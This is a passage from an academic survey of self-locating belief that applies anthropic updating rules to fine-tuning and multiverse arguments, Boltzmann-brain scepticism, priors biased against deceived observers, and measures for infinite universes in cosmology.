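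Multiplying the prior odds of 1:2 by each ratio gives the credence in four universes. In the general formulas, *q* is the probability that a given person has your evidence, which is 1/4 here.

| Rule | Factor for four universes, *p* = 1 | Credence in four | Factor for four universes, *p* = 1/10 | Credence in four | Factor for *n* universes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 2.73 | 0.58 | 3.85 | 0.66 | (1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*) / (*pq*) |
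| Self-Indication | 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 | *n* |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | 0.33 | 3.44 | 0.63 | (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p* |

When life is rare, all three rules favour the multiverse, contrary to Hacking and White. The rules agree closely here because four universes, each with a 1/10 chance of life, will seldom contain more than one person. They differ widely in a large multiverse. If *p* is one in a million and there are a trillion universes, the odds of the multiverse rise by a factor of about a million under Self-Sampling, four million under Compartmentalized Conditionalization and a trillion under Self-Indication. Someone who began with a credence of one in a billion in that multiverse would end with about 0.001 under Self-Sampling and 0.999 under Self-Indication.

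Of the three rules, only Compartmentalized Conditionalization has *q* in its formula, so mundane detail, such as the text of a book, adds to the support for a multiverse only under that rule.

### Whether the fine-tuning matters

Under Self-Indication, the factor is *n* whether life is rare or certain, so your existence favours the multiverse, but the discovery that life needs special conditions adds no further support. Suppose physicists first think *p* is equally likely to be 1 or 1/10, then discover that it is 1/10. Their credence in four universes rises from 0.38 to 0.63 under Self-Sampling and from 0.59 to 0.66 under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, but stays at 2/3 under Self-Indication. So a physicist who thinks the discovery of fine-tuning made a multiverse more probable can't be reasoning by Self-Indication.

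White noticed that an argument like Self-Indication doesn't depend on fine-tuning and counted this against the argument. White also claimed that stricter fine-tuning would weaken it, because each additional universe would then add fewer conscious beings. Isaacs and colleagues show that the second claim is wrong. With *p* = 1, the expected number of people is 4 in the multiverse and 1 in the single universe. With *p* = 1/10, it is 0.4 and 0.1. Stricter fine-tuning lowers both numbers in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 4.

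White's discussion also suggests that an argument from our existence to a multiverse must assume that we were more likely to exist if there were more people. Self-Sampling and Compartmentalized Conditionalization don't assume that. They still favour the multiverse in this model, because it is more likely to contain at least one observer, and observing anything rules out a world with none.

### Two theorems

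All three rules face serious objections, but Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that make it unlikely that a better rule would agree with White. Both theorems apply to any rule for getting from priors to posteriors that meets the following conditions.

- **Alike and independent universes.** In the prior, the contents of every universe follow the same probability distribution, whatever the other universes contain and however many there are.
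- **Local evidence.** If two universes are exact duplicates, their inhabitants have the same evidence.
- **No effect without a difference in evidence.** If the inhabited universes in two worlds match in their inhabitants' evidence, the rule doesn't favour either world over the other. Adding empty universes to a world therefore makes no difference.
- **Somebody exists.** The posterior probability that there are no observers is zero.

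The first theorem is that, under these conditions, the hypothesis of *n* universes becomes more probable relative to that of a single universe whenever *n* is greater than 1 and less than 1/*p*. In the toy model, the probability that exactly one universe has life is 0.1 if there is one universe and 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3 = 0.29 if there are four. People in the only inhabited universe have the same evidence whether or not there are three empty ones elsewhere, so these possibilities keep their relative weights, which favor the multiverse by a factor of 2.9. The multiverse could also have life in two or more universes, which can only increase this factor. Any rule that meets the conditions must therefore give a factor of at least 2.9.

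The second theorem removes the limit on *n* but also assumes that our evidence would not count against a multiverse if every universe were sure to have life. The factor is then at least (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*, which is the Self-Sampling formula from the table.

Isaacs and colleagues don't regard this extra condition as obviously right, and Self-Sampling can violate it. Suppose each inhabited universe has either one person or 99, with equal probability, and you can see that you are alone in yours. If there is only one universe and it has life, the expected share of people in your situation is 1/2. In a very large multiverse it is about 1/100. If every universe has life, Self-Sampling therefore favours the single universe by 50:1. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the multiverse by 1/*p*. If *p* is 1/10, Self-Sampling still favours the single universe by 5:1, but if *p* is one in a million,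 it favours the multiverse by 20,000:1. Hacking and White can't appeal to this exception, because they hold that the number of other universes has no bearing on our evidence.

### Where a critic can object

Hacking and White also accept that universes are alike and independent, since their comparison with dice depends on it. To defend their conclusion, they would have to let empty universes affect the result. You could imagine being assigned to a universe at random before anyone knows which universes have life. If one of four universes has life, there is a 1/4 chance that it is yours. Averaged over all the possibilities, the chance that your universe has life is 1/10 whether there are one or four universes, so the factor is 1, as White thinks. But this treats a lifeless universe as a place where you might have been. It also favours a world with one inhabited universe over a world with that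 universe and three empty ones, although nobody's evidence differs between them.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyce defends White in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*. Following Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust, Boyce includes "this universe exists" in the background knowledge. Given that this universe exists, its chance of being fine-tuned is the same however many others there are, so its fine-tuning is no further evidence for a multiverse. In *Fine-Tuning Indexical Evidence*, Boyce supports this defence with a formal model of indexical reasoning. Boyce (2025), in *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, allows that the mere existence of this universe may be evidence for others.

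That concession bears on whether there is a multiverse, because we know both that our universe exists and that it contains life. If alpha was four times as likely to exist with four universes as with one, its existence multiplies the odds of four universes against one by 4, and its fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. The credence in four universes is then 2/3, as under Self-Indication. Goff denies that alpha's existence is evidence at all, arguing that there are infinitely many possible universes, so alpha's probability of existing is infinitesimal for any finite number of actual ones. But if there were finitely many possible universes, all equally likely, the ratio would be 4 however many there were, and it isn't clear why an infinite number should change that.

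The assumption that universes are alike and independent is easier to attack. Isaacs and colleagues call it an idealization and note that a God who insisted on life somewhere would violate it, because a lone universe would then be sure to have life. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, rejects White's objection but doubts that we should treat a single universe's constants as the result of a lottery. Nothing in current cosmology requires us to, and an undiscovered theory of a single universe might explain their values. The toy model shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If a lone universe had a 1/2 chance of life while each universe in the multiverse still had 1/10, the factor under Self-Sampling would be 0.344/0.5, or about 0.69, and the credence in four universes would fall from 0.33 to 0.26.

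Independence can fail within the multiverse too. In the theory of eternal inflation, space as a whole never stops expanding exponentially, but separate regions do stop and become "bubble" universes. Goff points out that these could all have the same constants, and that only some versions of the theory let them vary. If a single random draw fixed the constants for all four universes in the toy model, either every room would contain a person or none would. The factors would return to 2.73, 4 and 1, their values without fine-tuning, and Self-Sampling would no longer favour the multiverse.

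Other kinds of dependence support the multiverse hypothesis. Boyce cites the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that new universes form from black holes and inherit similar constants. The constants that allow life overlap with those that produce many black holes, so on this theory a life-friendly universe is likely to be one of many related universes.

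## Theories on which most observers like you are deceived

Arguments about fine-tuning assume that physicists have measured the constants of nature roughly correctly. On some theories of the universe, most of the observers who remember reading about those measurements have false memories. These observers are Boltzmann brains, named after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the ordered region we live in might be a rare fluctuation in a universe otherwise in thermal equilibrium. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that a much smaller fluctuation could produce a physicist, and that smaller fluctuations are far more common. The smallest fluctuation that could produce an observer is a lone brain, which lasts a moment and has whatever memories its atoms happen to give it.

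### How a universe fills with brains

The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, includes a constant energy of empty space (Λ) that accelerates the universe's expansion. If Λ never changes, matter will thin out until almost nothing but this energy is left. According to quantum theory, such space has a tiny temperature, and anything with a temperature can fluctuate. Azhar and colleagues give the probability of a fluctuation with energy E at temperature T as proportional to e^(−E/T).

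In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll roughly estimates how often brains form. A working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, and its energy divided by the temperature of empty space is about 10^66. The rate is therefore about e^(−10^66), which is so small that it makes no difference whether it is per second or per billion years. Carroll compares two universes, each with the volume of the part we can observe.

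| | Lasts 10^18 seconds | Lasts e^(10^122) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | about e^(10^122) |

The shorter time is roughly the present age of the universe. The longer one is so long that multiplying it by e^(−10^66) hardly changes its exponent, since 10^122 − 10^66 is still 10^122 to more than fifty significant figures. Almost all of these brains would have chaotic experiences. Neal estimates that there are 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. If only one in that many brains had exactly your memories, there would still be about e^(10^122) brains with your memories, and at most 10^124 ordinary observers of any kind.

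This might not happen if empty space decays to a state of lower energy, through bubbles that spread at nearly the speed of light. To outpace the expansion of space, about one bubble would have to form in every region the size of the observable universe in a time comparable to the universe's present age. Carroll calculates that even then the chance of a bubble reaching the Earth in a given century is only about 10^−8. Carroll has also argued, with Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack, that empty space settles into a quantum state that does not change, so nothing happens in it and no brains form. That argument depends on disputed claims about quantum mechanics, so it is unsettled whether the standard model predicts Boltzmann brains.

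Looking around doesn't settle whether you are deceived either. Richard Feynman pointed out that if our surroundings were a random fluctuation, we should expect to find disorder wherever we looked next. You could wait a second, look again and find everything still in place. But Carroll replies that you would then have a memory of waiting, and in a universe full of brains formed by random fluctuations, nearly everyone with that memory never waited.

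### A theory nobody could use

Azhar and colleagues compare two theories from the point of view of a person in a particular mental state. On T1, every observer in that state is ordinary, while on T2 only a tiny fraction *q* are, and the rest are Boltzmann brains. The person assigns the theories credences p1 and p2, summing to 1, and treats herself as equally likely to be any of the observers in that state. In the table, each theory has a credence of 0.5 and *q* is one in a million.

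| | I am an ordinary observer | I am a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | p1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| T2 | *q* × p2 = 0.0000005 | (1 − *q*) × p2 = 0.4999995 |

The total credence in T2 is still 0.5. But Azhar and colleagues treat "I can do science" as equivalent to "I am an ordinary observer", because a brain has no reason to trust its memories or its reasoning. Almost all of the probability of T2 is then in the cell where she can't do science, so if T2 is true, she almost certainly can't know anything about the universe, including the evidence for T2. They conclude that there is no point in pursuing T2, though they think no sound argument could show it to be false.

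The conclusion requires *q* to be much smaller than p1/p2. Suppose the evidence favours T2 so strongly that p1 is one in a billion, and *q* is one in a million. If she assumes that she can do science, T2 is then about a thousand times as probable as T1, so she should work with T2. Carroll's numbers make *q* so small that no realistic evidence could produce this result.

Carroll calls theories like T2 "cognitively unstable" because nobody can both accept one and have good reason to accept it. Such a theory implies that the apparent evidence for it is random. He recommends giving these theories a prior of zero, or very close to it. Azhar and colleagues agree that the theories are unstable but disagree about the prior. A prior measures how believable a theory is, whereas they reject T2 because scientists can't use it. They claim less than Carroll, and their position is easier to defend. Carroll's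 policy would make a person confident that the universe will not last long enough to fill with brains, because the alternative would be inconvenient.

### Whether ordinary evidence is enough

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but thinks Bayes' theorem can handle them without a special principle. Suppose there are 1,000 possible orderly experiences, which ordinary observers can have, and a billion disorderly ones, which only Boltzmann brains have. On the theory without Boltzmann brains, each orderly experience occurs once. On the theory with them, random fluctuations add a million occurrences of every possible experience. Your present experience is orderly, so it makes up 1/1,000 of all experiences on the theory without Boltzmann brains and about one in a billion on the theory with them. It therefore favours the theory without them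 by about a million to one.

In general, let O and D be the numbers of orderly and disorderly experiences, *n* the number of times ordinary observers have each orderly one, and *b* the number of times brains have each experience of either kind. The evidence then favours the theory without brains by a factor of

1 + (*b* × D) / ((*n* + *b*) × O).

When *b* is much larger than *n*, this is close to 1 + D/O, so adding more brains barely changes it. The strength of the evidence comes from the range of disorderly experiences a brain could have had instead of yours.

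Page's calculation uses Self-Sampling, with the brains in the reference class. The other rules give different answers to the same example.

| Rule | Factor for the theory with brains, relative to the theory without |
|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 1 |
| Self-Sampling | about 1/1,000,000 |
| Self-Indication | 1,000,001 |

The Self-Indication Assumption reverses Page's conclusion because it favors theories with more observers who have your experience, and a million Boltzmann brains have exactly that experience. Anyone who uses the assumption to reject the Doomsday argument must also accept that an orderly experience is strong evidence for a universe full of such brains. Carroll notes that weighting theories by their number of observers undermines the usual case against Boltzmann brains.

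Azhar and colleagues also object that Page relies on readers being able to follow and check the argument even if they are Boltzmann brains. They are right, but their own calculation relies on its readers in the same way.

Dorr and Arntzenius apply *proportion* to a case they call Brains or No Brains and reach much the same result as Page. You might have the experience of sitting in a comfortable room, typing and drinking tea. This experience takes up a far smaller share of observer-time if most observers are short-lived brains in a cold void, so having it strongly favours No Brains. Dorr and Arntzenius add that No Brains may need an extra mechanism to stop the brains forming, which could make it less simple and so lower its prior. In Page's example, its prior would have to be a million times lower than its rival's to cancel the evidence. The greater the proportion of brains on the rival theory,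 the more unequal the priors would have to be, and the harder they would be to justify.

### The pill bottle

Carroll's charge of instability assumes that evidence can't support the conclusion that the same evidence is unreliable. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that it can. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle you believe contains aspirin, then look at the label. The label says the bottle contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles. If you trust the label, you have taken a drug that makes labels untrustworthy, but if you don't trust it, you seem to have no reason to think you took the drug.

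The apparent paradox disappears once we fill in the probabilities. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that nothing except Labelscramble could distort your vision. Then you could see this label only if you had taken the drug, so you should conclude that you had. Your reason, that the experience was more likely if you had taken it, doesn't depend on your being able to read labels.

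In another version, you know that some bottles carry the label of a randomly chosen real drug, and that Labelscramble produces a string of 100 random characters. Suppose there are 10,000 drugs and 50 possible characters. A randomly labelled bottle then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing this label, while Labelscramble would produce the label's first 100 characters about once in 10^170 cases. The label is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, and almost conclusive evidence that you have not taken Labelscramble.

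Elga thinks being a Boltzmann brain is like the second version, since a brain would almost never have an experience as coherent as yours. So even if you accept indifference, you needn't conclude that you are a brain. But you should give almost no credence to being an ordinary human in a universe full of brains, because in such a universe you would probably be a brain. That leaves two kinds of explanation. Either you are an ordinary human in a universe too small to contain brains, and the cosmological evidence has misled you, or you are the victim of something else, such as a conspiracy, a psychotic episode or alien scientists who keep your brain in a vat. Explanations of the second kind ordinarily have negligible probability, but they could become serious if the evidence for a large universe grew so strong that an ordinary human in a small one would almost never encounter it.

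### Doubting the science or your senses

Dogramaci and colleagues present this as a dilemma. If standard scientific methods strongly support a theory on which most centres with your evidence are hallucinating, and you accept indifference, you have to doubt either the methods or your own senses. They apply the same reasoning to technology. If engineers were about to put many people into vats and give them ordinary-seeming experiences, someone who accepts indifference and trusts their own senses would have to be confident that the project would fail.

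Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, argues that doubting the science might not always be a milder step than doubting your own experience. In his example, you collect 100 coins from fountains, sofas and shop tills, take them alone into the woods and toss each one once, and all of them land tails. The chance of this is about 1 in 10^30, and Pittard thinks it would be more reasonable to suspect a vivid dream than to accept it as luck. Likewise, if the evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains seemed as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies, it might be more plausible that you had imagined the evidence than that the whole scientific community had gone so far wrong.

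Pittard concedes that the actual evidence is too weak to create much pressure of this kind. For now, doubting the science means doubting an extrapolation of ΛCDM into the extremely distant future, which gives up little. Maggiani (2025) similarly argues that ΛCDM needs a deeper theory to complete it, and that the existence of many possible completions compatible with our evidence already dissolves the problem.

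Rejecting indifference would avoid the dilemma. In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) assume that you were justified in thinking yourself an ordinary observer before you heard of any of this cosmology. Suppose the odds that you were a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100. Your total evidence is orderly, and a brain is less likely than an ordinary observer to have it, so it can only lower those odds. You can then believe that the universe is full of brains exactly like yours and remain confident that you are not one of them.

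Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argued that indifference has an absurd consequence. It seemed to imply that your credence that most brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains can be at most one half, even on the assumption that you are a reliable ordinary observer. Pittard traces this to their premise that such a hypothesis is always initially improbable. Suppose that only 10% of brains with orderly experience are Boltzmann brains, and consider everyone who remembers tossing 100 fair coins. About 1 in 10^30 of the ordinary observers among them remember 100 tails. A Boltzmann brain's memory has nothing to do with real coins, so if every number of tails from 0 to 100 is equally likely, 1 in 101 of the Boltzmann brains remember 100 tails. Among those who remember 100 tails, Boltzmann brains therefore outnumber ordinary observers by about 10^27 to 1, although they are a small minority overall.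 In the draft with Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, Dogramaci and Schoenfield have since accepted that their arguments give no new reason to reject indifference.

Builes offers a more limited change. According to Dogramaci and colleagues, he prefers a principle that requires equal credence only between centres that exist at the same time, because he is sympathetic to presentism, the view that only present things exist. Boltzmann brains mostly form long after the last ordinary observers have died, so this principle would not require you to give equal credence to being one of them. Nor would it require O'Leary, when he wakes in his locked trunk, to think it equally likely that it is 1:00 and that it is 2:00.

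### A prior biased against the deceived

Dogramaci and colleagues examine what happens if we drop indifference and give deceived centres a lower ur-prior than undeceived centres in the same world. One reason is that many replies to scepticism apply only to oneself. For example, you may have to trust your own senses to inquire into anything, but you don't have to trust everybody else's. But under indifference, you can be confident that you are undeceived only if you are confident that most people like you are undeceived.

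They represent the bias by a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.1, a deceived centre gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. A discount of that size is much too weak to help against Boltzmann brains. With a million matching brains for each ordinary observer, your credence in being ordinary would be 1 / (1 + 1,000,000*d*), which is about 1 in 100,000 when *d* is 0.1. For that credence to reach 0.999, *d* would have to be about one in a billion. With e^(10^122) brains, the bias would have to amount to near certainty that you are not deceived.

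Even a mild bias causes problems with chance. On Monday only one person exists, in a green room that they correctly see as green. That night the person dies and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a new person is born on Tuesday in a white room lit with green light and wrongly takes the room to be green. If it lands tails, the new person is born in a green room. Nobody else ever exists.

As in Elga's argument about Beauty, your credence in heads should be 1/2 if you know that it is Monday. The two Monday centres must therefore have equal priors. The Tuesday centre after tails is also undeceived, so it gets the same prior, and the Tuesday centre after heads gets *d* times as much. If you are certain to be one of these people, the prior probability of heads is

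(1 + *d*) / (3 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.1 this is 1.1/3.1, or about 0.355, although the coin is fair. With no bias (*d* = 1) it is 1/2. With *d* = 0 the deceived person has no weight, which leaves one centre after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. The result is then 1/3, the thirder's answer.

The table compares this with two ways of setting the prior for heads to 1/2, both with *d* = 0.1.

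| Prior | Heads, Monday | Heads, Tuesday (deceived) | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Not anybody | Heads overall | Heads, given Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the future chance | 10/31 | 1/31 | 10/31 | 10/31 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.5 |
| Biased Self-Sampling | 20/44 | 2/44 | 11/44 | 11/44 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.645 |
| Biased Self-Indication | 10/40 | 1/40 | 10/40 | 10/40 | 9/40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

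Biased Self-Sampling matches the chance overall, but someone who knows that it is Monday will expect a fair coin to land heads with probability 20/31. Biased Self-Indication matches the chance in both columns by adding, in the heads world, a probability of 9/40 that you are nobody. But once you take into account that you exist, your credence in heads is 11/31, or 0.355 again. So this version treats your existence as evidence and has the consequences that the Presumptuous Philosopher illustrates.

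### Predictable changes of mind

Bias also creates a problem in cases without a coin or a duplicate. Suppose your eyes are closed, and you know that you will see a red wall when you open them. There is a 1% chance that the wall is white and trick lighting makes it look red. You are not deceived while your eyes are closed, but once you open them you are deceived if the lighting is a trick, so biased Self-Indication discounts that possibility. With *d* = 0.1, your credence in the trick falls from 1% to about 0.1%, though you see what you knew you would see. This violates Reflection, the principle that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. You could also make yourself more confident that the lighting is normal by choosing to open your eyes. Thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem violate Reflection too, but only in cases that involve tampering with memory.

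You could avoid the change by discounting a person's whole life if any part of it is deceived. Dogramaci and colleagues test this with a case in which Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and identical evidence. If a fair coin lands heads, both are about to die. If it lands tails, both live, but Harry will hallucinate a red room while Sally sees a real one. In the tails world, Harry is therefore discounted even before he hallucinates. Under biased Self-Indication, each of them should then have a credence of 2/3.1, or about 0.645, in heads and so in imminent death, although the coin gives it a chance of only 1/2.

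The bias also needs a definition of "deceived". If it means that your experience doesn't match your surroundings, then someone who knowingly turns on a red light in a white room is deceived, and the bias will push her towards believing that the walls are red. If it means that the credences your evidence makes rational are inaccurate, the definition is circular, because the bias is supposed to help determine which credences are rational. A physical criterion would avoid both problems. For example, we could make it unlikely that you are a Boltzmann brain by heavily discounting every centre in the late universe. Dogramaci and colleagues mention this only to illustrate a brute-force solution, and they have no principled definition to replace it.

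## Universes with infinitely many observers

All three updating rules count observers and need the counts to be finite, which cosmology doesn't guarantee. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, points out that if space is flat or open and has the simplest topology, it is infinite and contains infinitely many planets. And if the energy of empty space never changes, Boltzmann brains will keep forming forever.

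### Why testing a theory needs an assumption about location

Bostrom's argument relies on black holes emitting radiation at random. Any object has some tiny chance of coming out of one, including a human brain in any possible state. If there are infinitely many black holes, then with probability 1 each possible human experience occurs in some brain. On one theory of such a universe, the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 K, which is what astronomers measure, and on another it is 3.1 K. The probability that someone reads 2.7 K is 1 on both theories, so the fact that someone does can't favour either.

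Hartle and Srednicki accept a conclusion of this kind, but Bostrom finds it absurd. He argues that insisting our observations are accurate doesn't avoid the conclusion, because random processes also produce accurate observers, such as an astronomer with a working telescope in a rare patch of space where the radiation happens to be at 2.7 K. He instead states the evidence as "we read 2.7 K" and applies Self-Sampling, since the data bear on the theory only through an assumption about where we are likely to be. On the 3.1 K theory, only a minute fraction of observers read 2.7 K, so our reading counts heavily against it.

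The assumption refers to a fraction of observers, and Bostrom keeps that fraction well defined by supposing that the number of observers is enormous but finite.

### An infinite corridor

To see why he needs this, imagine a corridor with infinitely many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one person in each. Odd-numbered rooms have red doors and even-numbered rooms have blue ones. You are in one of the rooms and can't see its door. How likely is it to be red?

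Within-world indifference requires you to give every room the same credence. If that credence is one in a billion, the credences for the first two billion rooms add up to 2, and any other positive credence also adds up to more than 1 over enough rooms. If it is zero, the credences add up to zero, although you are certain to be in one of the rooms. This second problem relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Dorr and Arntzenius don't require countable additivity, so they can give each room zero and the whole corridor 1. But then equal credence in the rooms no longer determines how likely a red door is.

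Each of the three rules has a problem here. Compartmentalized Conditionalization can keep the corridor's prior unchanged but can't divide it among the rooms. Self-Sampling requires dividing infinity by infinity. Under Self-Indication the confirmation factor is infinite, so any infinite universe with a positive prior is infinitely favored over every finite one whatever the evidence, and two infinite universes can't be compared.

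One remedy is to count the first *n* rooms and see where the share of red doors settles as *n* grows. The answer depends on the order in which you count the rooms.

| Order of counting | First ten rooms | Share of red doors in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| By number | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1/2 |
| Two blue, then one red | 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, 10, 12, 5, 14 | 1/3 |
| Nine red, then one blue | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 2 | 9/10 |

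The lists contain the same rooms, each exactly once, and differ only in order. A suitable order can give the share any value from 0 to 1.

### Symmetry or simplicity

The philosopher John Norton responds by giving up probability. According to *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020), which disputes his argument, Norton holds that chances in a fair infinite lottery can't depend on how we label the tickets. It follows that any two infinite sets of tickets have the same chance if each leaves out infinitely many tickets. In the corridor, take the rooms whose numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and those that leave a remainder of 2. Each set has the same chance as the two combined, which is impossible for ordinary probabilities unless the chance is zero. Norton concludes that we should give up on evaluating multiverse theories by the chance of being in a particular place.

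Dorr and Arntzenius instead give up the symmetry, which they state as a principle about partners. If everyone has exactly one partner and is exactly one person's partner, you should be as likely to have a given property as your partner is. Suppose we arrange everyone in the corridor in an endless line, with no first or last person, so that every third person has a red door and your partner is the next person in the line. Exactly one of you, your partner and your partner's partner has a red door, so your chance of having one is 1/3. If we rearrange the line so that every second person has a red door, the same reasoning gives 1/2. The principle can be consistent only if we are certain that there aren't infinitely many observers. Dorr and Arntzenius think this is a decisive reason to reject it, since we have no grounds for such certainty.

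Dorr and Arntzenius use a case they call Chessboard to illustrate what can replace it. Black and white houses cover an infinite plain in a chessboard pattern, and one person grows up locked inside each house. The natural credence in being in a black house is 1/2, which is the limit of the share of people in black houses within larger and larger circles around any point. One can order the houses in a list that gives another limit, but the list has to make ever larger jumps across the plain for no reason except to produce that number. Dorr and Arntzenius already hold that reasonable priors favour simple theories, so they see no special difficulty in favouring simple ways of counting.

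One could object that distance can be redefined so that the jumpy list is the one that spreads out evenly. They answer that physics uses the ordinary distance, not the contrived one, and that one can make any theory look simple by inventing vocabulary for it.

### When two ways of counting are simple

Simplicity doesn't always pick out a single answer. In another of Dorr and Arntzenius's cases, Uneven Road, houses stand along an infinite road with a wall across it. They are 100 metres apart west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. Growing circles contain a hundred western houses for each eastern one, so they give a credence of 100/101 to being in the west. If we instead extend a stretch of road by repeatedly adding one house at each end, the credence is 1/2.

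In another case, the Cliff, the houses on an infinite half-plane get smaller and more closely packed towards a cliff along its northern edge. Halfway between each black house and the cliff is a grey house, and halfway between the grey house and the cliff is a white one. One house in three is black if we count along a line running north, but 4/7 are black if we count along a line running east, because black houses are then twice as common as grey ones, which are twice as common as white ones.

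Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average in such cases. A *cosmological measure* μ is a rule that assigns a share to each property in a given world, even if infinitely many observers have the property. The shares behave like probabilities: they run from 0 to 1, and the shares of two exclusive properties add up. For a detailed hypothesis H about the whole universe, the proposal is

C(I am F | H) = sum over measures of (weight of μ) × (expected value of μ(F), given H).

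The weights add up to 1, and simpler measures generally get more weight. If the two ways of counting the Cliff are equally simple, your credence in being in a black house should be (1/3 + 4/7) / 2, or about 0.45.

Dorr and Arntzenius also consider a more permissive view, on which any simple measure is a reasonable basis for belief. They object that we can alter the Cliff so that one count puts nearly everyone in a black house and the other puts nearly everyone in a house of some other colour. Someone who adopted the first count outright would then have to treat finding that their house was not black as overwhelming evidence against the Cliff, and someone who adopted the second outright would have to treat finding that it was black the same way. They think both reactions are needlessly dogmatic.

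### Two ways to cut off an infinite universe

Physicists face the same difficulty with eternal inflation, which endlessly produces new pocket universes. According to *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, a pocket that forms when an unstable vacuum decays is itself infinite inside, so it contains either no observers or infinitely many, and the number of pockets is infinite too. Growing circles don't help, because their closest equivalents in spacetime generally contain infinitely many observers. Cosmologists call the problem of getting definite probabilities from such a universe the *measure problem*.

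Most proposals impose a cutoff. We count two types of observation made before some boundary, then take the limit of their ratio as the boundary moves later and later. For the proper-time cutoff, we start with a small patch of space, send out imaginary clocks from every point in it, and stop counting when the clocks reach a time *t*. This rule is one of the simplest, but it conflicts strongly with observation.

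The conflict comes from exponential growth. Suppose that the rate at which pockets form doubles every million years. Wherever we put the boundary, for each pocket that has just reached 13.7 billion years, there are 2^700, or about 5 × 10^210, that have just reached 13 billion. In string theory the fastest-expanding vacuum would grow on a vastly shorter timescale, and the same paper puts the factor at about e^(10^60). Younger pockets may have fewer observers each, but not by such a large factor. So under this measure the probability of living as late as we do is about e^(−10^60), which is known as the *youngness* problem. Observers just one minute younger than us would vastly outnumber us, and the most common observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form by random fluctuation in the hot early universe. A typical observer would measure a background temperature far above 2.7 K. Dorr and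 Arntzenius add that, by this measure, even someone who accounted for everything we know about the past and present would have to expect to start roasting at any moment.

*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) sets the cutoff by how much space has expanded instead of by clock time. Imagine dust spread evenly over the starting patch and carried along as space expands. We stop counting wherever the dust has thinned to a certain density. A fast-growing vacuum now gains no advantage, because it reaches the cutoff sooner. A mild bias towards youth remains. Distances between galaxies grow by only about 5% between the ages of 13 and 13.7 billion years, so the younger pockets are favoured by a factor of about 1.05^3, or 1.16.

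Whether this measure also avoids Boltzmann brains depends on the physics. In De Simone and colleagues' simplest model, a high-energy parent vacuum decays into a habitable one, which eventually decays into a vacuum where nothing lives. All the ordinary observers and all the brains are in the habitable vacuum. The table gives the ratio of brains to ordinary observers. The bottom row, which follows from their equations, covers the case where the habitable vacuum can occasionally jump back up to the parent.

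| Conditions | Brains per ordinary observer |
|---|---|
| The habitable vacuum decays faster than its parent | about (rate of brain formation) / (decay rate of the habitable vacuum) |
| It decays more slowly, with no jumps back | grows without limit |
| It decays more slowly, with rare jumps back | about (rate of brain formation) / (rate of jumps back) |

The rates are so extreme that a factor of 10^500 can be treated as roughly 1. Suppose that Boltzmann brains form at Carroll's rate, e^(−10^66), and that the habitable vacuum decays faster than its parent. If the habitable vacuum decays at a rate of e^(−10^50), there are practically no brains, but at e^(−10^80) there are about e^(10^80) brains for every ordinary observer. Physicists have only rough estimates of such rates, so they can't say for certain that the scale-factor cutoff passes this test.

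According to De Simone and colleagues, the *stationary* measure, a modification of the proper-time cutoff, predicts that we should see extreme values of the strength of gravity, but the actual value is well within the range that permits life. Measures that count only what a single path through spacetime can affect or be affected by, such as the *causal diamond* measure, avoid this problem, but their predictions depend on how the multiverse began. *Boltzmann babies* nonetheless favours the causal diamond because its prediction for the energy of empty space agreed better with the data than any rival's.

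### The sleeper and the cutoff

Cutoffs also change ordinary probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you sleep for a minute or for five billion years, and everybody eventually wakes. Wherever we put the cutoff, many of the long sleepers have not yet woken. Space expands enough in five billion years that, among people who have woken before the cutoff, short sleepers outnumber long ones by about 2:1. The measure therefore gives a short sleep a probability of 1/2 when you fall asleep and 2/3 when you wake, although you were certain to wake and have learned nothing else.

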